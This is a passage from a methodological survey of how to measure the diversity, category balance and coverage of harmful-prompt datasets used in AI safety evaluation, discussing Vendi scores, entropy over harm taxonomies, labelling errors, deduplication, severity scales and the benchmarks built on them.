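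Graph entropy scores also cluster near the maximum. Su, Velayuthan and colleagues (2026) tested three of the 22 measures in their software tool, *emb-diversity*, on sets of 1,000 short texts. The maximum graph entropy for a set of that size is about 6,906.8. News texts alone scored 6,898.4, a mixture of news and scientific abstracts scored 6,897.5, and a mixture of four sources scored 6,902.2. All three scores are within 0.14% of the maximum, and adding the second source slightly lowered the score. It is hard to tell from the scores alone whether such small differences matter.

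### The Vendi Score

Friedman and Dieng wanted a score that reads as a number of things. Their Vendi Score is an effective number, like the effective number of bigrams in the last section, but it takes similarity into account:

Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λᵢ · log λᵢ)

The λs are the eigenvalues of K/n, the similarity table divided by the number of prompts. They add up to 1, and each gives the share of the set that lies along one independent direction. If the prompts fall into groups, with identical prompts within each group and nothing in common between groups, each group has one eigenvalue equal to its share of the set.

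This is the case for Set B, whose four topics each have a share of 2/8, so its score is exp(−4 · 0.25 · log 0.25) = 4.

In set A, each row of K contains one 1 and seven 0.8s, which add up to 6.6. The direction that all the prompts share therefore has an eigenvalue of 6.6/8 = 0.825. The seven remaining directions represent differences between prompts, and each has an eigenvalue of (1 − 0.8)/8 = 0.025. The entropy is 0.825 × 0.192 + 7 × 0.025 × 3.689 = 0.804, and exp(0.804) is about 2.24. By this measure, the eight theft prompts are slightly more diverse than two unrelated requests.

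Ratios between effective numbers are meaningful because doubling the number of equally common, wholly dissimilar topics doubles the score. In the test with four sources, the Vendi Score rose from 90 for news alone to 138, 179 and 203 as Su, Velayuthan and colleagues added the other three. But they added them roughly in order from least to most internally diverse, and the last one, YouTube text, scored 193 by itself, so most of the final value may have come from that source rather than from the mixing.

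The score is also cheap to compute. For 10,000 texts it took Su and colleagues about 3% of the time that mean pairwise distance took. It has several properties that can mislead, though:

- With cosine similarity it can't exceed the length of the embedding. An encoder that produces 384 numbers can't register more than 384 effective topics, however many a dataset contains.
- Small differences add up. If set A had 80 objects with the same similarity of 0.8, it would score 3.9, almost as much as the four unrelated topics in set B.
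- Merging datasets can lower it. Two equally large sets with nothing in common have a joint score of twice the geometric mean of their own scores. Merging one that scores 40 with one that scores 5 gives 28.
- Opposite embeddings count as the same. Two that point in exactly opposite directions score 1, just like two identical ones, although encoders probably rarely produce such pairs.

*Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?* (2024) found that the Vendi score stabilizes with fewer than 10,000 samples when the similarity function has a bounded number of dimensions, as cosine similarity on embeddings does. The score did not stabilize with the Gaussian kernel, another common choice. When datasets are small or differ in size, comparing random subsets of the same size is safest.

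Safety researchers already use the score. *ShieldCLIP* (2026), which compares collections of unsafe prompts for image generators, reports it alongside Self-BLEU. The pairing is sensible because the score depends on embeddings and Self-BLEU depends on words. Pairing the score with mean pairwise distance adds much less. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) notes that two scores computed from the same similarity table should be expected to agree, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

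### Rare requests, duplicates and quality

The Vendi Score weights each direction by its share of the set, so rare requests hardly affect it. To change this, Pasarkar and Dieng (2024), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, introduced an adjustable order, q:

Vendi Score of order q = (Σ λᵢ^q)^(1/(1 − q))

At q = 1 the formula is undefined, but its limit is the ordinary score. Smaller values of q give more weight to rare items and larger values give more to common ones. Consider again the set of 100 prompts for the school chatbot, with 95 requests for rumours and one for each of five other kinds. Suppose the 95 are identical in meaning and the six kinds have nothing in common:

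| Order q | Rumour set | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 | 8.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.1 | 4.86 | 7.08 | 4.00 |
| 0.5 | 2.17 | 4.06 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 1.32 | 2.24 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 1.46 | 4.00 |
| ∞ | 1.05 | 1.21 | 4.00 |

Pasarkar and Dieng recommend an order between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring the diversity of a generative model's output, and infinite order for detecting duplication. In the rumour set, a low order reveals the rare kinds that the ordinary score barely reflects. But it also magnifies small differences, and at order 0.5 the eight theft prompts score higher than set B. At order 0, the score counts every direction with a nonzero share. For real text, that count usually equals either the number of prompts or the length of the embedding. Reporting the score at two or three orders would show whether a comparison depends on the order chosen.

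Gibberish is a problem for embedding scores too, because an encoder may place a failed generation far from everything else. Nguyen and Dieng (2024), in *Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores and Their Application to Diverse Experimental Design*, multiply the Vendi Score by the average quality of the items. For harmful prompts, quality could be 1 if the prompt is readable and asks for something harmful, and 0 otherwise. The result can be read as an effective number of good prompts. Nguyen and Dieng considered putting quality into the similarity table instead, but then the score would not reliably increase with quality. For example, halving every item's quality would not change the score, because the eigenvalues are rescaled to add up to 1.

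Multiplying by average quality doesn't remove the incentive to include rubbish. Eight copies of one good prompt have a Vendi Score of 1 and an average quality of 1, for a weighted score of 1. Replacing four of them with four unrelated strings of gibberish raises the Vendi Score to 4 and lowers average quality to 0.5, so the weighted score doubles to 2. Nguyen and Dieng designed the measure to guide searches for new drugs and materials, where the goal is a diverse batch of promising candidates. For auditing a finished dataset, filtering out the rubbish first still seems better.

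### The axiomatic critique

Mironov and Prokhorenkova propose three axioms that any diversity score should satisfy for sets of a fixed size. *Monotonicity* requires the score to rise whenever some distances between items increase and none decrease. *Uniqueness* requires it to fall when a duplicate replaces a unique item. *Continuity* requires that tiny changes in distance don't make the score jump. None of the 14 measures they examined satisfies all three.

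Mean pairwise distance fails on uniqueness. In *Geometric Kernel Diversity*, Ban, Roh and colleagues (2026) give an example with two points at 0 and two at ½. Moving one point from ½ to ¼ creates a third distinct location but lowers the mean distance from 0.33 to 0.29. The determinant also fails on monotonicity. In a three-item example from Mironov and Prokhorenkova, raising one similarity from 0.2 to 0.3 increases the determinant from 0.278 to 0.312.

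The Vendi Score also fails on both. In another example, moving one of three points on a circle away from the other two lowers the score from 1.941 to 1.916, because the outer points were already more than a right angle apart and moving them further apart brings them closer to being opposites. Ban and colleagues found similar failures with a Gaussian kernel, which has no negative values, so the problem is not specific to cosine similarity.

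Mironov and Prokhorenkova constructed two measures that satisfy all the axioms, but both are infeasible to compute except on small sets. Ban and colleagues offer a more practical measure for points in ordinary Euclidean space, which includes embeddings. It surrounds each item with a region of volume 1 and measures the volume that the regions cover together. Two items at distance r score 1 + r/√(r² + 4σ²), which is 1 for duplicates and approaches 2 as the items move apart. The user has to choose σ, the scale at which items count as different. In high dimensions, random sampling gives a close approximation in reasonable time.

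The axioms themselves are open to a serious objection for harmful-prompt sets, because a score that satisfies them can't reflect how evenly exact duplicates are spread across requests. Mironov and Prokhorenkova prove that uniqueness and continuity together make it irrelevant which items have the duplicates. A set with 95 copies of one request and one copy each of five others must then score the same as a set that divides 100 copies as evenly as possible among the six. A developer would want to know if one request or template dominates a dataset, so failing uniqueness may be acceptable in a score that detects this. Failing monotonicity is harder to defend, although the examples show only that it can happen, not how often it does in real data.

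### EmbDivBench: testing the scores on known differences

In October 2026, Su and colleagues used their benchmark, EmbDivBench, to test 21 measures on datasets whose relative diversity is known in advance. They sort the measures into four families. Distance-based measures, such as mean pairwise distance and Chamfer distance, directly summarise the distances between embeddings. Geometry-based measures, such as cluster inertia and the log-determinant, describe the shape of the cloud of points. Distribution-based measures include the Vendi Score, and graph-based measures include spanning-tree length and graph entropy.

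Each dataset has 10,000 items. The items belong to categories, and the categories belong to broader groups. For each of Stirling's three properties, Su and colleagues built a sequence of five datasets that changes that property and holds the others fixed:

| Property | What changes across the five datasets | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 categories | Even spread, 10 groups |
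| Balance | From an even spread to one category with half the items | 50 categories, 10 groups |
| Disparity | 50 categories from 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 groups | Even spread, 50 categories |

Every sequence was built five times with different random choices, in a simulated version and a text version. The simulated version consists of artificial points scattered around chosen centres. The text version uses sentences from English Wikipedia, with article topics as categories and broader subject areas as groups. MiniLM, a small encoder, turned each sentence into an embedding of 384 numbers. The measures were computed from the embeddings alone, without category labels.

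The result for each measure is the rank correlation between its scores and the true order of the five datasets, which ranges from 1 for the correct order to −1 for the reverse. With only five datasets, swapping two adjacent ones lowers the correlation to 0.9, so an average of 0.88 corresponds to roughly one such swap per sequence.

On the simulated points, six measures, including graph entropy, the Vendi Score and mean pairwise distance, averaged at least 0.9 on all three properties with little variation between runs. No measure met that standard on Wikipedia sentences. Graph entropy had the highest average over the three properties, at 0.88. The best measures in the other three families were cluster inertia (0.85), Chamfer distance (0.82) and the Vendi Score (0.77). Mean pairwise distance dropped to about half its simulated result, and the log-determinant's correlation with disparity fell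 from 1.00 to 0.24.

Labeling errors may explain part of the drop. One of the researchers checked 750 sentences and found that 17.9% were not about their assigned topic. The rate didn't vary systematically across the five levels of a sequence, so the errors probably blurred the differences between datasets without changing their order.

Su and colleagues counted a measure as specific if it correlated at least 0.9 with one property and at most 0.2, in either direction, with the other two. No measure met this standard in either version. A developer therefore can't tell from a higher score whether a dataset has more kinds of harm, a more even spread across them, or kinds that are further apart. The researchers suggest Chamfer distance or spanning-tree length for variety, graph entropy for balance, and spanning-tree length for disparity. For general use, they suggest graph entropy first and then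 the Vendi Score. They advise against mean pairwise distance.

These recommendations need some care with harmful prompts, because every dataset in the benchmark had at least ten categories. None was like toy set A, in which all the prompts resemble one another about equally. Graph entropy gives such a set a perfect score even when it is narrow, and developers who work from templates can easily produce something close to it. Graph entropy is also hard to use on datasets of different sizes, since it adds up a term for every item. Averaging the terms doesn't entirely fix this, because the maximum still depends on the number of items. The Vendi Score did somewhat worse on the benchmark, but its known failures seem less damaging for harmful prompts.

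The texts also differed from harmful prompts in length, language and structure. Su and colleagues used only English encyclopaedia sentences of 100 to 300 characters. Direct harmful requests are often shorter, and adversarial ones are much longer and combine a request with a tactic. The benchmark also tests only whether a measure ranks datasets correctly, not how large a difference must be to matter for training or testing a model. Repeating the experiment on labelled harmful prompts, with harm categories in place of Wikipedia topics, would be fairly simple.

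### Why the encoder matters

Changing the encoder can change which measure works. Su and colleagues repeated the Wikipedia test with two larger encoders of similar size, Qwen3 and E5. Mean pairwise distance, which had been weak on both variety and balance with MiniLM, did reasonably well on both with Qwen3, but with E5 it was strong on balance and weak on variety. With MiniLM, graph entropy tracked disparity better than spanning-tree length did (0.80 against 0.68), but averaged over the three encoders it did worse (0.61 against 0.70). With every encoder, disparity was the hardest of the three properties to detect, and no measure did perfectly on all three.

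An encoder also determines what kind of diversity a score describes. Su, Velayuthan and colleagues collected 826 essays by people and 826 by language models on the same questions, and scored both sets with two encoders, one trained on meaning and the other on writing style:

| Score | Encoder | Human essays | Model essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendi Score | Meaning | 89.0 | 83.8 |
| Vendi Score | Style | 3.3 | 1.57 |
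| Mean pairwise distance | Meaning | 0.825 | 0.824 |
| Mean pairwise distance | Style | 0.348 | 0.089 |

The two groups of essays were nearly equal in variety of meaning, which is unsurprising because they answered the same questions. In style, the model essays had less than half the effective number and about a quarter of the mean distance of the other group. A generated set of harmful prompts could plausibly differ from a crowd-written one in the same way, covering an equally wide range of requests in a much narrower range of styles. A developer who used only an encoder trained on meaning would miss this difference in style.

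Vendi Scores from the two encoders are not comparable, so scores of 89 for meaning and 3.3 for style don't mean that the essays contain 27 times as many meanings as styles. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) notes that the score's absolute value depends on both the encoder and the similarity function, and compares systems only under the same encoder. Several measures became much worse at predicting human ratings of diversity when *Measuring Dataset Diversity from a Geometric Perspective* (2026) replaced cosine similarity with a Gaussian-type kernel. A published Vendi Score is close to useless for comparison unless the encoder and similarity function are reported.

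Conclusions can still hold across encoders when the differences in diversity are large. In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), the same idea-generation method had the highest Vendi Score under all five encoders tested. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) also found that its conclusions held for three encoders, although one deviated slightly more on diversity. Both papers compared methods for creative writing or idea generation, not prompt datasets, but repeating the scoring with several encoders is easy enough to do for prompt datasets too. If two encoders disagree about which of two harmful-prompt sets is more diverse, the difference is probably too small to report.

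Long prompts are also a problem because an encoder may not read the whole text. *One Model, Many Modes* notes that a popular encoder, all-mpnet-base-v2, cuts texts off at 384 tokens, while the paper's other two encoders can read 8,192. A typical WildJailbreak prompt, at about 142 tokens, would fit within either limit. But if a much longer prompt put the harmful request at the end, the embedding would represent only the text before it. The *emb-diversity* tool can split a long text into chunks and average their embeddings. This includes the request, but a single sentence may have little effect on an average over several paragraphs.

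Even when an encoder processes the whole prompt, the embedding reflects the text around the request as well as the request itself, so fifty role-play stories built around the same request might score as high as fifty different requests. For adversarial sets that record the plain request behind each prompt, it would make sense to score the plain requests and the full prompts separately.

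## Counting harm categories

A high Vendi Score can show that a set's prompts differ from one another, but not which harms they ask for or whether any harms are missing. To find that out, someone has to sort the prompts into the categories of a taxonomy and count the prompts in each. The list of counts is called a category histogram.

### From a histogram to an effective number

The simplest number to draw from a histogram is how many categories contain at least one prompt. This measures variety but ignores balance. Shannon entropy, applied earlier to bigrams, reflects both:

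H = −Σ p(c) · log p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of prompts in category c, and the logarithm is natural. Empty categories add nothing to H. As before, exp(H) converts the entropy into an effective number, this time of categories. Evenness is H divided by the logarithm of the number of filled categories. *Measuring Diversity in Heterogeneous Information Networks* (2020) classes it as a measure of balance alone.

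The table shows three ways of spreading eight prompts over a list of four categories:

| Prompts per category | Categories filled | H | exp(H) | Evenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 4 | 1.39 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 5, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 1.07 | 2.93 | 0.77 |
| 4, 4, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.69 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

For the second row, H is 5/8 × 0.470 + 3 × 1/8 × 2.079 = 1.074, and exp(1.074) is about 2.93. The set covers all four categories but is slightly less diverse, by this measure, than a set split equally among three. Evenness shouldn't be reported alone, because a set can be perfectly even while missing half the categories, as in the third row.

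Real histograms can look lopsided and still score well. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, give the counts for 398 HarmBench prompts:

| HarmBench category | Prompts |
|---|---|
| Copyright violations | 100 |
| Cybercrime | 67 |
| Misinformation | 65 |
| Illegal activities | 63 |
| Chemical or biological harm | 56 |
| Harassment | 25 |
| General harm | 22 |

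The effective number of categories is 6.33 out of a possible 7, although the largest category has more than four times as many prompts as the smallest. Moderate imbalance lowers entropy only slightly, so the counts are worth publishing along with the score.

The score also ignores disparity. It treats prompts in the same category as identical and prompts in different categories as having nothing in common, so toy set A would score 1 under most taxonomies.

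### The same prompts under different lists

Merging or splitting categories changes the score even if the prompts stay the same. Toy set B, with its two prompts each on exam cheating, forged notes, snooping and rumours, can score anything from 1 to 8:

| Categories | Counts | exp(H) |
|---|---|---|
| School misconduct | 8 | 1.00 |
| Dishonesty; harm to others | 4, 4 | 2.00 |
| Cheating and forgery; snooping; rumours | 4, 2, 2 | 2.83 |
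| The four topics | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 4.00 |
| A separate category for every prompt | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 8.00 |

A general rule connects the rows:

H(fine list) = H(coarse list) + Σ p(c) · H(within c)

The sum runs over the coarse categories, and H(within c) is the entropy of the split inside category c. This entropy can't be negative, so splitting a category never lowers the score and merging categories never raises it. A developer could make any dataset look more diverse by labelling it with a longer list of categories.

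Comparing two datasets under the same list of categories doesn't fully solve the problem, because the choice of list can determine which dataset scores higher. Suppose a new taxonomy divides the crowded category of the 5-1-1-1 set into three, and its five prompts split 2-2-1. The set's effective number rises from 2.93 to 5.66. If the evenly spread set's two prompts in that category both fall into the same new one, its effective number stays at 4, which is now the lower score.

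Published taxonomies differ by at least this much. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) point out in *SORRY-Bench* that one earlier dataset has a broad category for illegal items while another separates theft from illegal drug use. To compare ten earlier datasets on equal terms, they had GPT-4 sort 3,656 prompts into a new list of 44 categories. Requests about fraud were over three times as common as requests about self-harm. They then built a test set with ten prompts in each category, which gives an effective number of exactly 44.

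That balance holds only at the category level. The 44 categories belong to four broader domains, with 19 in crimes and torts (civil wrongs) and five in hate speech. Counted by domain, the same 440 prompts have an effective number of 3.40 out of 4. Intellectual property is one of the 44 categories, so it gets about 2% of the prompts, compared with 25% in HarmBench. When every category gets the same number of prompts, whoever draws up the list also decides how much weight each harm gets. Weighting by prevalence, covered later, would base those weights on users' behaviour instead.

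One way to judge a taxonomy is to check whether its categories correspond to differences in how chatbots behave. Stewart and colleagues fitted statistical models to most of the results from 81 chatbots on the 398 HarmBench prompts, then used the models to predict the remaining results. A model that gave each chatbot a single tendency to refuse had a prediction error of 0.322 at best. Giving each chatbot a separate tendency for each of the seven harm categories reduced the error to 0.255, so the categories do capture some differences in behavior.

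But a simpler grouping did nearly as well. HarmBench also sorts its prompts by type of request, with 199 direct requests, 99 that come with a longer context, and the 100 copyright prompts. With these three groups the error was 0.258, which is 0.003 higher than with the seven categories. That difference is smaller than the variation between repeated runs, so the results give little reason to prefer seven categories to three. The effective number of categories is 6.33 for the seven-category grouping and 2.83 for the three-group one.

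### How labelling errors enter

A histogram counts labels, and labels can be wrong. The labeller may misjudge whether a prompt is harmful, which changes which prompts are counted, or may put a harmful prompt in the wrong category.

Errors in both harmfulness labels and category labels can be common in difficult cases. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), people relabelled prompts from WildGuardMix, a dataset for training safety filters, and switched 27.5% of them between harmful and harmless. A strong guard model had misclassified these prompts, so the rate for the whole dataset is probably much lower. In *ATBench* (2026), three graduate students labelled 50 records of unsafe behaviour by AI agents. They agreed with the final labels 84.7% of the time on the type of real-world harm but only 67.3% of the time on how the agent had failed. Records of agents' actions may be harder or easier to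 classify than short prompts.

Random labelling errors usually make an uneven set look more diverse. For example, 800 prompts split 500-100-100-100 have a true effective number of 2.93. If 15% of the labels are wrong and the errors are spread evenly over the other three categories, the expected counts are 440-120-120-120 and the effective number rises to 3.26. The number of categories filled is even more sensitive to errors, since one mislabelled prompt can make an empty category look filled.

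Systematic errors can have the opposite effect. If a labeller always files forged notes under exam cheating, this effectively merges the two categories and lowers toy set B's score from 4 to 2.83. Checking a random sample of labels by hand would reveal both problems, and reporting which categories were confused with each other is more useful than reporting a single accuracy figure.

Some prompts also belong in more than one category. A request to forge a sick note to get out of an exam involves both forgery and cheating. *Aegis2.0* (2025), which presents a labelled dataset for training filters, lets annotators choose several categories and publishes two histograms. One counts each prompt in the category that most annotators chose, breaking ties at random, and leaves out categories with fewer than 150 prompts. The other counts a prompt in every category that at least one annotator chose. The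 two histograms can give different effective numbers for the same annotations, and dropping small categories removes the rare harms that a reader might be looking for.

Errors also spread when researchers reuse datasets. Practitioners interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) said that when they reused a dataset, they inherited its definitions and categories of harm along with its prompts. Some had found labelling errors in these datasets.

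### Near-duplicates and missing categories in a pooled set

Duplicates distort a histogram because it counts every copy. If the five prompts in the largest category of the 5-1-1-1 set were all rewordings of one request, removing four of them would leave 1-1-1-1. The effective number would rise from 2.93 to 4, although the set would contain no new harms.

In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (May 2026), Wang, Yu and Zhang pooled prompts from HarmBench, AdvBench and StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests. They embedded the prompts with MiniLM and removed near-duplicates, meaning prompts with a cosine similarity of 0.85 or more. This removed 183 prompts, about one in six. They also removed five that a model had flagged as involving child sexual abuse.

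| Source | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (without copyright or contextual prompts) | 200 | 200 |
| AdvBench | 520 | 360 |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 285 |
| Written by the researchers | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 1,063 | 875 |

Deduplication removed 31% of AdvBench's prompts and none of HarmBench's. HarmBench may still overlap with the other datasets, because deduplication keeps one copy of each prompt, and the copy it kept may have been HarmBench's. AdvBench's losses could come from repetition within AdvBench, overlap with other datasets, or both.

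The threshold also matters. The idealised version of toy set A, where every pair of prompts has a similarity of 0.8, would lose no prompts. In the pooled set, about 73 of the 382,000 remaining pairs (0.019%) had a similarity above 0.80. A slightly stricter threshold would therefore have removed at most about 73 more prompts, though requests that share a meaning but few words might still score well below it.

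Wang and colleagues classified the pool using nine categories adapted from AILuminate, a taxonomy published by the industry consortium MLCommons. They report that two of its categories, "privacy" and "suicide and self-harm", were absent from all three benchmarks, so they wrote the 30 extra prompts to fill the gap. The finding is alarming if it means that three widely used test sets contain no requests about suicide.

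The absence probably reflects how prompts were labelled more than which prompts were included. *HarmBench* (2024), the paper that introduced that test set, lists assisting suicide under illegal activities, encouraging self-harm under harassment, and privacy violations under general harm. In *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026), researchers sorted 170 AdvBench prompts by hand under another taxonomy and put 22 of them in a privacy category. Wang and colleagues carried over the original dataset's labels for 56% of their pool, so a suicide request filed under illegal activities would stay in the equivalent category. A language model labelled the other 44%. Its reported confidence was high for 96.1% of these labels, but that is weaker evidence than a human check.

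The extra prompts also show how much the choice of summary matters. Suppose the other 845 prompts were spread evenly over seven categories, and the 30 new ones were split equally between the two previously empty categories. The number of categories filled would rise from 7 to 9, but the effective number would rise only to about 7.8. Fifteen prompts are enough to show that a test includes privacy, but they would give only a rough estimate of how often a chatbot fails on it.

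### Severity as a second axis

Two prompts in the same category can differ enormously in how much damage they could do. Faking one product review and emptying a pension fund, for example, are both fraud. Category counts can't show this difference, so a dataset also needs a severity label, and few have one. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, January 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels.

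Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SciHazard*, offer one of the more explicit scales. Their benchmark has 2,400 hazardous questions from 12 scientific disciplines, each rated from L1 to L5. The level depends on how strictly regulations control the thing asked about and on what the user seems to want:

| Apparent aim of the question | Least regulated | Most regulated |
|---|---|---|
| Defence or compliance | L1 | L1 |
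| Basic understanding | L1 | L3 |
| Improving something with both legitimate and harmful uses | L2 | L5 |
| Explicit weaponisation | L3 | L5 |

The SciHazard researchers used the scale to compare their questions with those in earlier scientific benchmarks. SafeScientist, a set of 240 questions, had 76% at L5, while two larger sets, SOSBench and SafeSci, leaned towards the lower levels. Even if SafeScientist's other questions were spread evenly over L1 to L4, its effective number of levels would be 2.42 out of 5. SciHazard's questions were spread across all five levels. The researchers argue that earlier benchmarks neglected L3, which includes serious legal violations and harm to individuals, and L4, which includes disruption of whole systems.

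Three language models assigned the levels by majority vote, and experts decided the cases the models couldn't settle. Experts who rated a sample of 360 questions agreed exactly with the models on 91.38% and were never more than one level away. This agreement is good, partly because the rubric leaves little to judgement. But the sampled questions came from SciHazard's disciplines, and the paper doesn't report a separate check for the older benchmarks. SciHazard's designers also wrote the scale, so it is unsurprising that their benchmark looks balanced on it.

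An even spread across severity levels isn't obviously the right target. A team worried about rare catastrophes might reasonably want most of its questions at L5. Li, Xiong and colleagues consider many of the L5 questions in SafeScientist practically infeasible, but their scale doesn't measure likelihood.

Another reason entropy is a poor summary of severity is that it ignores the order of the levels. A set split equally between L1 and L5 has an effective number of 2, and so does a set split equally between L4 and L5. A table of categories against severity levels is more informative because it shows, for example, whether all the fraud prompts are mild.

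### Clusters in place of a taxonomy

If every taxonomy is partly arbitrary, an alternative is to derive the groups from the prompts themselves. Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, using five datasets: Aegis 2.0, BeaverTails, WildGuardMix, AILuminate's test prompts and a set from the company GretelAI. They planned to sample 1,635 prompts from each, or 8,175 in all.

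They embedded every prompt with MiniLM, projected the embeddings onto a two-dimensional map with UMAP, and divided the map into six clusters with K-means. GPT-4 then named the clusters, and the names included hate, suicide and self-harm, illegal weapons, privacy, and criminal planning. On the map, GretelAI's prompts leaned towards privacy and WildGuardMix's towards self-harm.

To measure how well the clusters separate, they used the silhouette score, which is the average over all prompts of:

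s = (b − a) ÷ max(a, b)

Here a is a prompt's average distance to the others in its cluster, and b is its average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. The score is close to 1 for tight, well-separated clusters and around 0 for overlapping ones. Their score of 0.470 corresponds to a prompt being about half as far from its own cluster as from the nearest other one.

This is weaker support than it seems, because Bennion and colleagues clustered the data after projecting it with UMAP. UMAP places similar items close together but can distort the distances between them, as they acknowledge. A good score on the projection doesn't establish that the clusters are equally distinct in the original 384-dimensional embeddings. The researchers also tried several encoders, projections and settings and chose among them partly by silhouette score, so 0.470 is one of the best scores they found.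 Scoring the same clusters on the original embeddings would be a simple check.

The number of clusters is also uncertain, since one standard method suggested five and another suggested six. Bennion and colleagues chose six partly because the Aegis 2.0 taxonomy had led them to expect more categories, so the taxonomy influenced the number of clusters before they named any of them.

GPT-4 then named the clusters by picking labels from the Aegis 2.0 list. It saw four prompts from each cluster, which would contain well over a thousand on average. It could have answered "other" but never did. Repeating the request gave consistent labels, but they could still be wrong. Having people label a random hundred prompts from each cluster would show whether a label such as "suicide and self-harm" describes most of the cluster or only the prompts near its centre.

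The researchers calculated their sample size for an 85% confidence level to accommodate smaller datasets. This allows a 15% chance of finding a difference where there is none, three times the conventional 5%. Their stated formula gives about 42 prompts per cluster at that level, but they report 109. The larger sample is not a problem, but neither figure measures how strong the two leanings are.

Prompt length is the most serious problem. The median prompt was between 55 and 136 characters long in Aegis, BeaverTails and AILuminate, but over 700 in GretelAI and WildGuardMix, the two datasets that stood out on the map. Embeddings also reflect the text around a request, so the clusters may partly separate long scenarios from short questions. Bennion and colleagues mention length as a possible confound, but isolating its effect would require clustering prompts of similar length or reducing each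 one to its plain request.

GretelAI's leaning towards privacy is still plausible, since the researchers describe privacy as the focus of its work. The claim about WildGuardMix has less support. In general, clustering seems useful for finding groups that a taxonomy has missed, but it replaces the choice of categories with choices of encoder, projection and number of clusters, which are harder for a reader to inspect.

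### Harms that nobody has listed

A fixed taxonomy covers only the harms that someone has thought of. A dataset that divides its prompts evenly over ten categories has the maximum effective number of categories, 10, whether the taxonomy is nearly complete or omits half of the possible harms. One practitioner in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* considered a dataset representative because it had samples from every category in a published taxonomy. Judging a dataset this way uses the same taxonomy to plan it and to test its coverage.

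Yu and colleagues found that most safety benchmarks are open to this objection. They sorted the 210 in their review by the kind of risk each was designed to detect:

| Kind of risk | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Known risks, tested with predefined triggers | 170 |
| Risks that people anticipate but don't yet understand well, including searches for new examples | 33 |
| Problems documented in other research but rarely treated as safety risks | 5 |
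| Risks that nobody had anticipated | 2 |

Only 72 of the 210 stated which risks they left out. The review covers tests of bias and other behaviour as well as sets of harmful prompts, so the figure of 170 in 210 does not describe harmful-prompt datasets alone. Deciding which group each one belongs to also involves judgement. For example, *WILDTEAMING at Scale* is one of the 33 because it searches for new examples of risks that researchers already understand.

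A longer list of harm categories helps to some extent, because it can reveal gaps that the benchmarks' own lists don't show. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) built its taxonomy from government regulations and company policies, and found that 21 of its 45 mid-level categories appeared in at most one of the earlier benchmarks it examined. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) sorted 194,955 benchmark questions by the risks in European Union rules and found none about evading human oversight, self-replication or automating AI research.

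Researchers can also revise the list of categories based on the prompts they are classifying. When Xie and colleagues were developing their 44 categories, GPT-4 could label a prompt "others" if no category fit or the right one was unclear. Four of the researchers read these prompts and decided whether to add a category or divide an existing one, repeating the process until all four agreed that no more changes were needed. This process can find harms missing from the taxonomy, but only if they appear in at least one existing dataset.

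*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) automates the updates and searches beyond existing datasets, in 16 sources of government policy and legislation. A language model extracts clauses that might describe a risk. Other models then work down the four levels of the AIR-Bench taxonomy and either match each clause to an existing category or propose a new one at the lowest level. People review the proposals, and models write prompts for the new categories. The first update added 21 risks to the original 314, including theft of a model's weights, autonomous cyberattacks and the use of synthetic media to manipulate elections.

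This keeps a taxonomy current, but it only partly answers the objection. The new categories came from 31 policy clauses, 17 of them from the United States, so they are harms that a government had already written down. An early filter also discards any clause that doesn't mention a concrete harm such as weapons, fraud or hate speech, which could exclude the least familiar risks. The software can add categories only at the lowest level, under existing headings, so a person would still need to change the structure to add a wholly new type of harm.

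A taxonomy that grows also makes scores from different dates hard to compare. A test set with equal numbers of prompts in every category would have had an effective number of categories of 314 before the update and 335 after it. To compare an older dataset with a newer one, a researcher would have to relabel both with the same version of the taxonomy.

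## Coverage: how much of a target a dataset reaches

Measuring coverage requires a target, whereas diversity can be computed from the dataset alone. The eight prompts in toy set B cover four of the six kinds of dubious request that the school chatbot receives, or 67%. If the target were a list of weapons offences, the same prompts would cover none of it.

*SoSBENCH* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses "coverage" both with and without a target. The benchmark has 3,000 hazardous science questions, and the paper claims broader coverage than AdvBench and StrongREJECT. As evidence, the researchers embedded 300 prompts from each dataset, projected them onto a two-dimensional map, and found that their own prompts took up more of it. Without a reference set, such a map can only show spread. Coverage has a clearer meaning in the method they used to build the benchmark. They collected terms that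 regulations treat as hazardous, and counted a term as fully covered once a prompt containing it had drawn harmful answers from all three small models used for checking. The number of terms still uncovered is informative, even if one disagrees with the list or the test.

### Distance to the nearest prompt

When the target is a reference set, the simplest measure is:

nearest-neighbour coverage = share of reference prompts that have at least one dataset prompt within distance r

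Suppose the embeddings are points on a line and ten reference prompts lie at 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The table compares three small datasets:

| Dataset | Positions | Mean pairwise distance | Coverage, r = 0 | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 0, 30, 60 | 40 | 10% | 20% | 30% | 100% |
| Even | 1, 4, 7 | 4 | 30% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Clumped | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 50% | 60% | 70% | 100% |

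The wide set has ten times the spread of the even set, but at a radius of 1 it covers only 20% of the target, while the even set covers 90%. The wide set covers less because two of its three prompts are far from the target.

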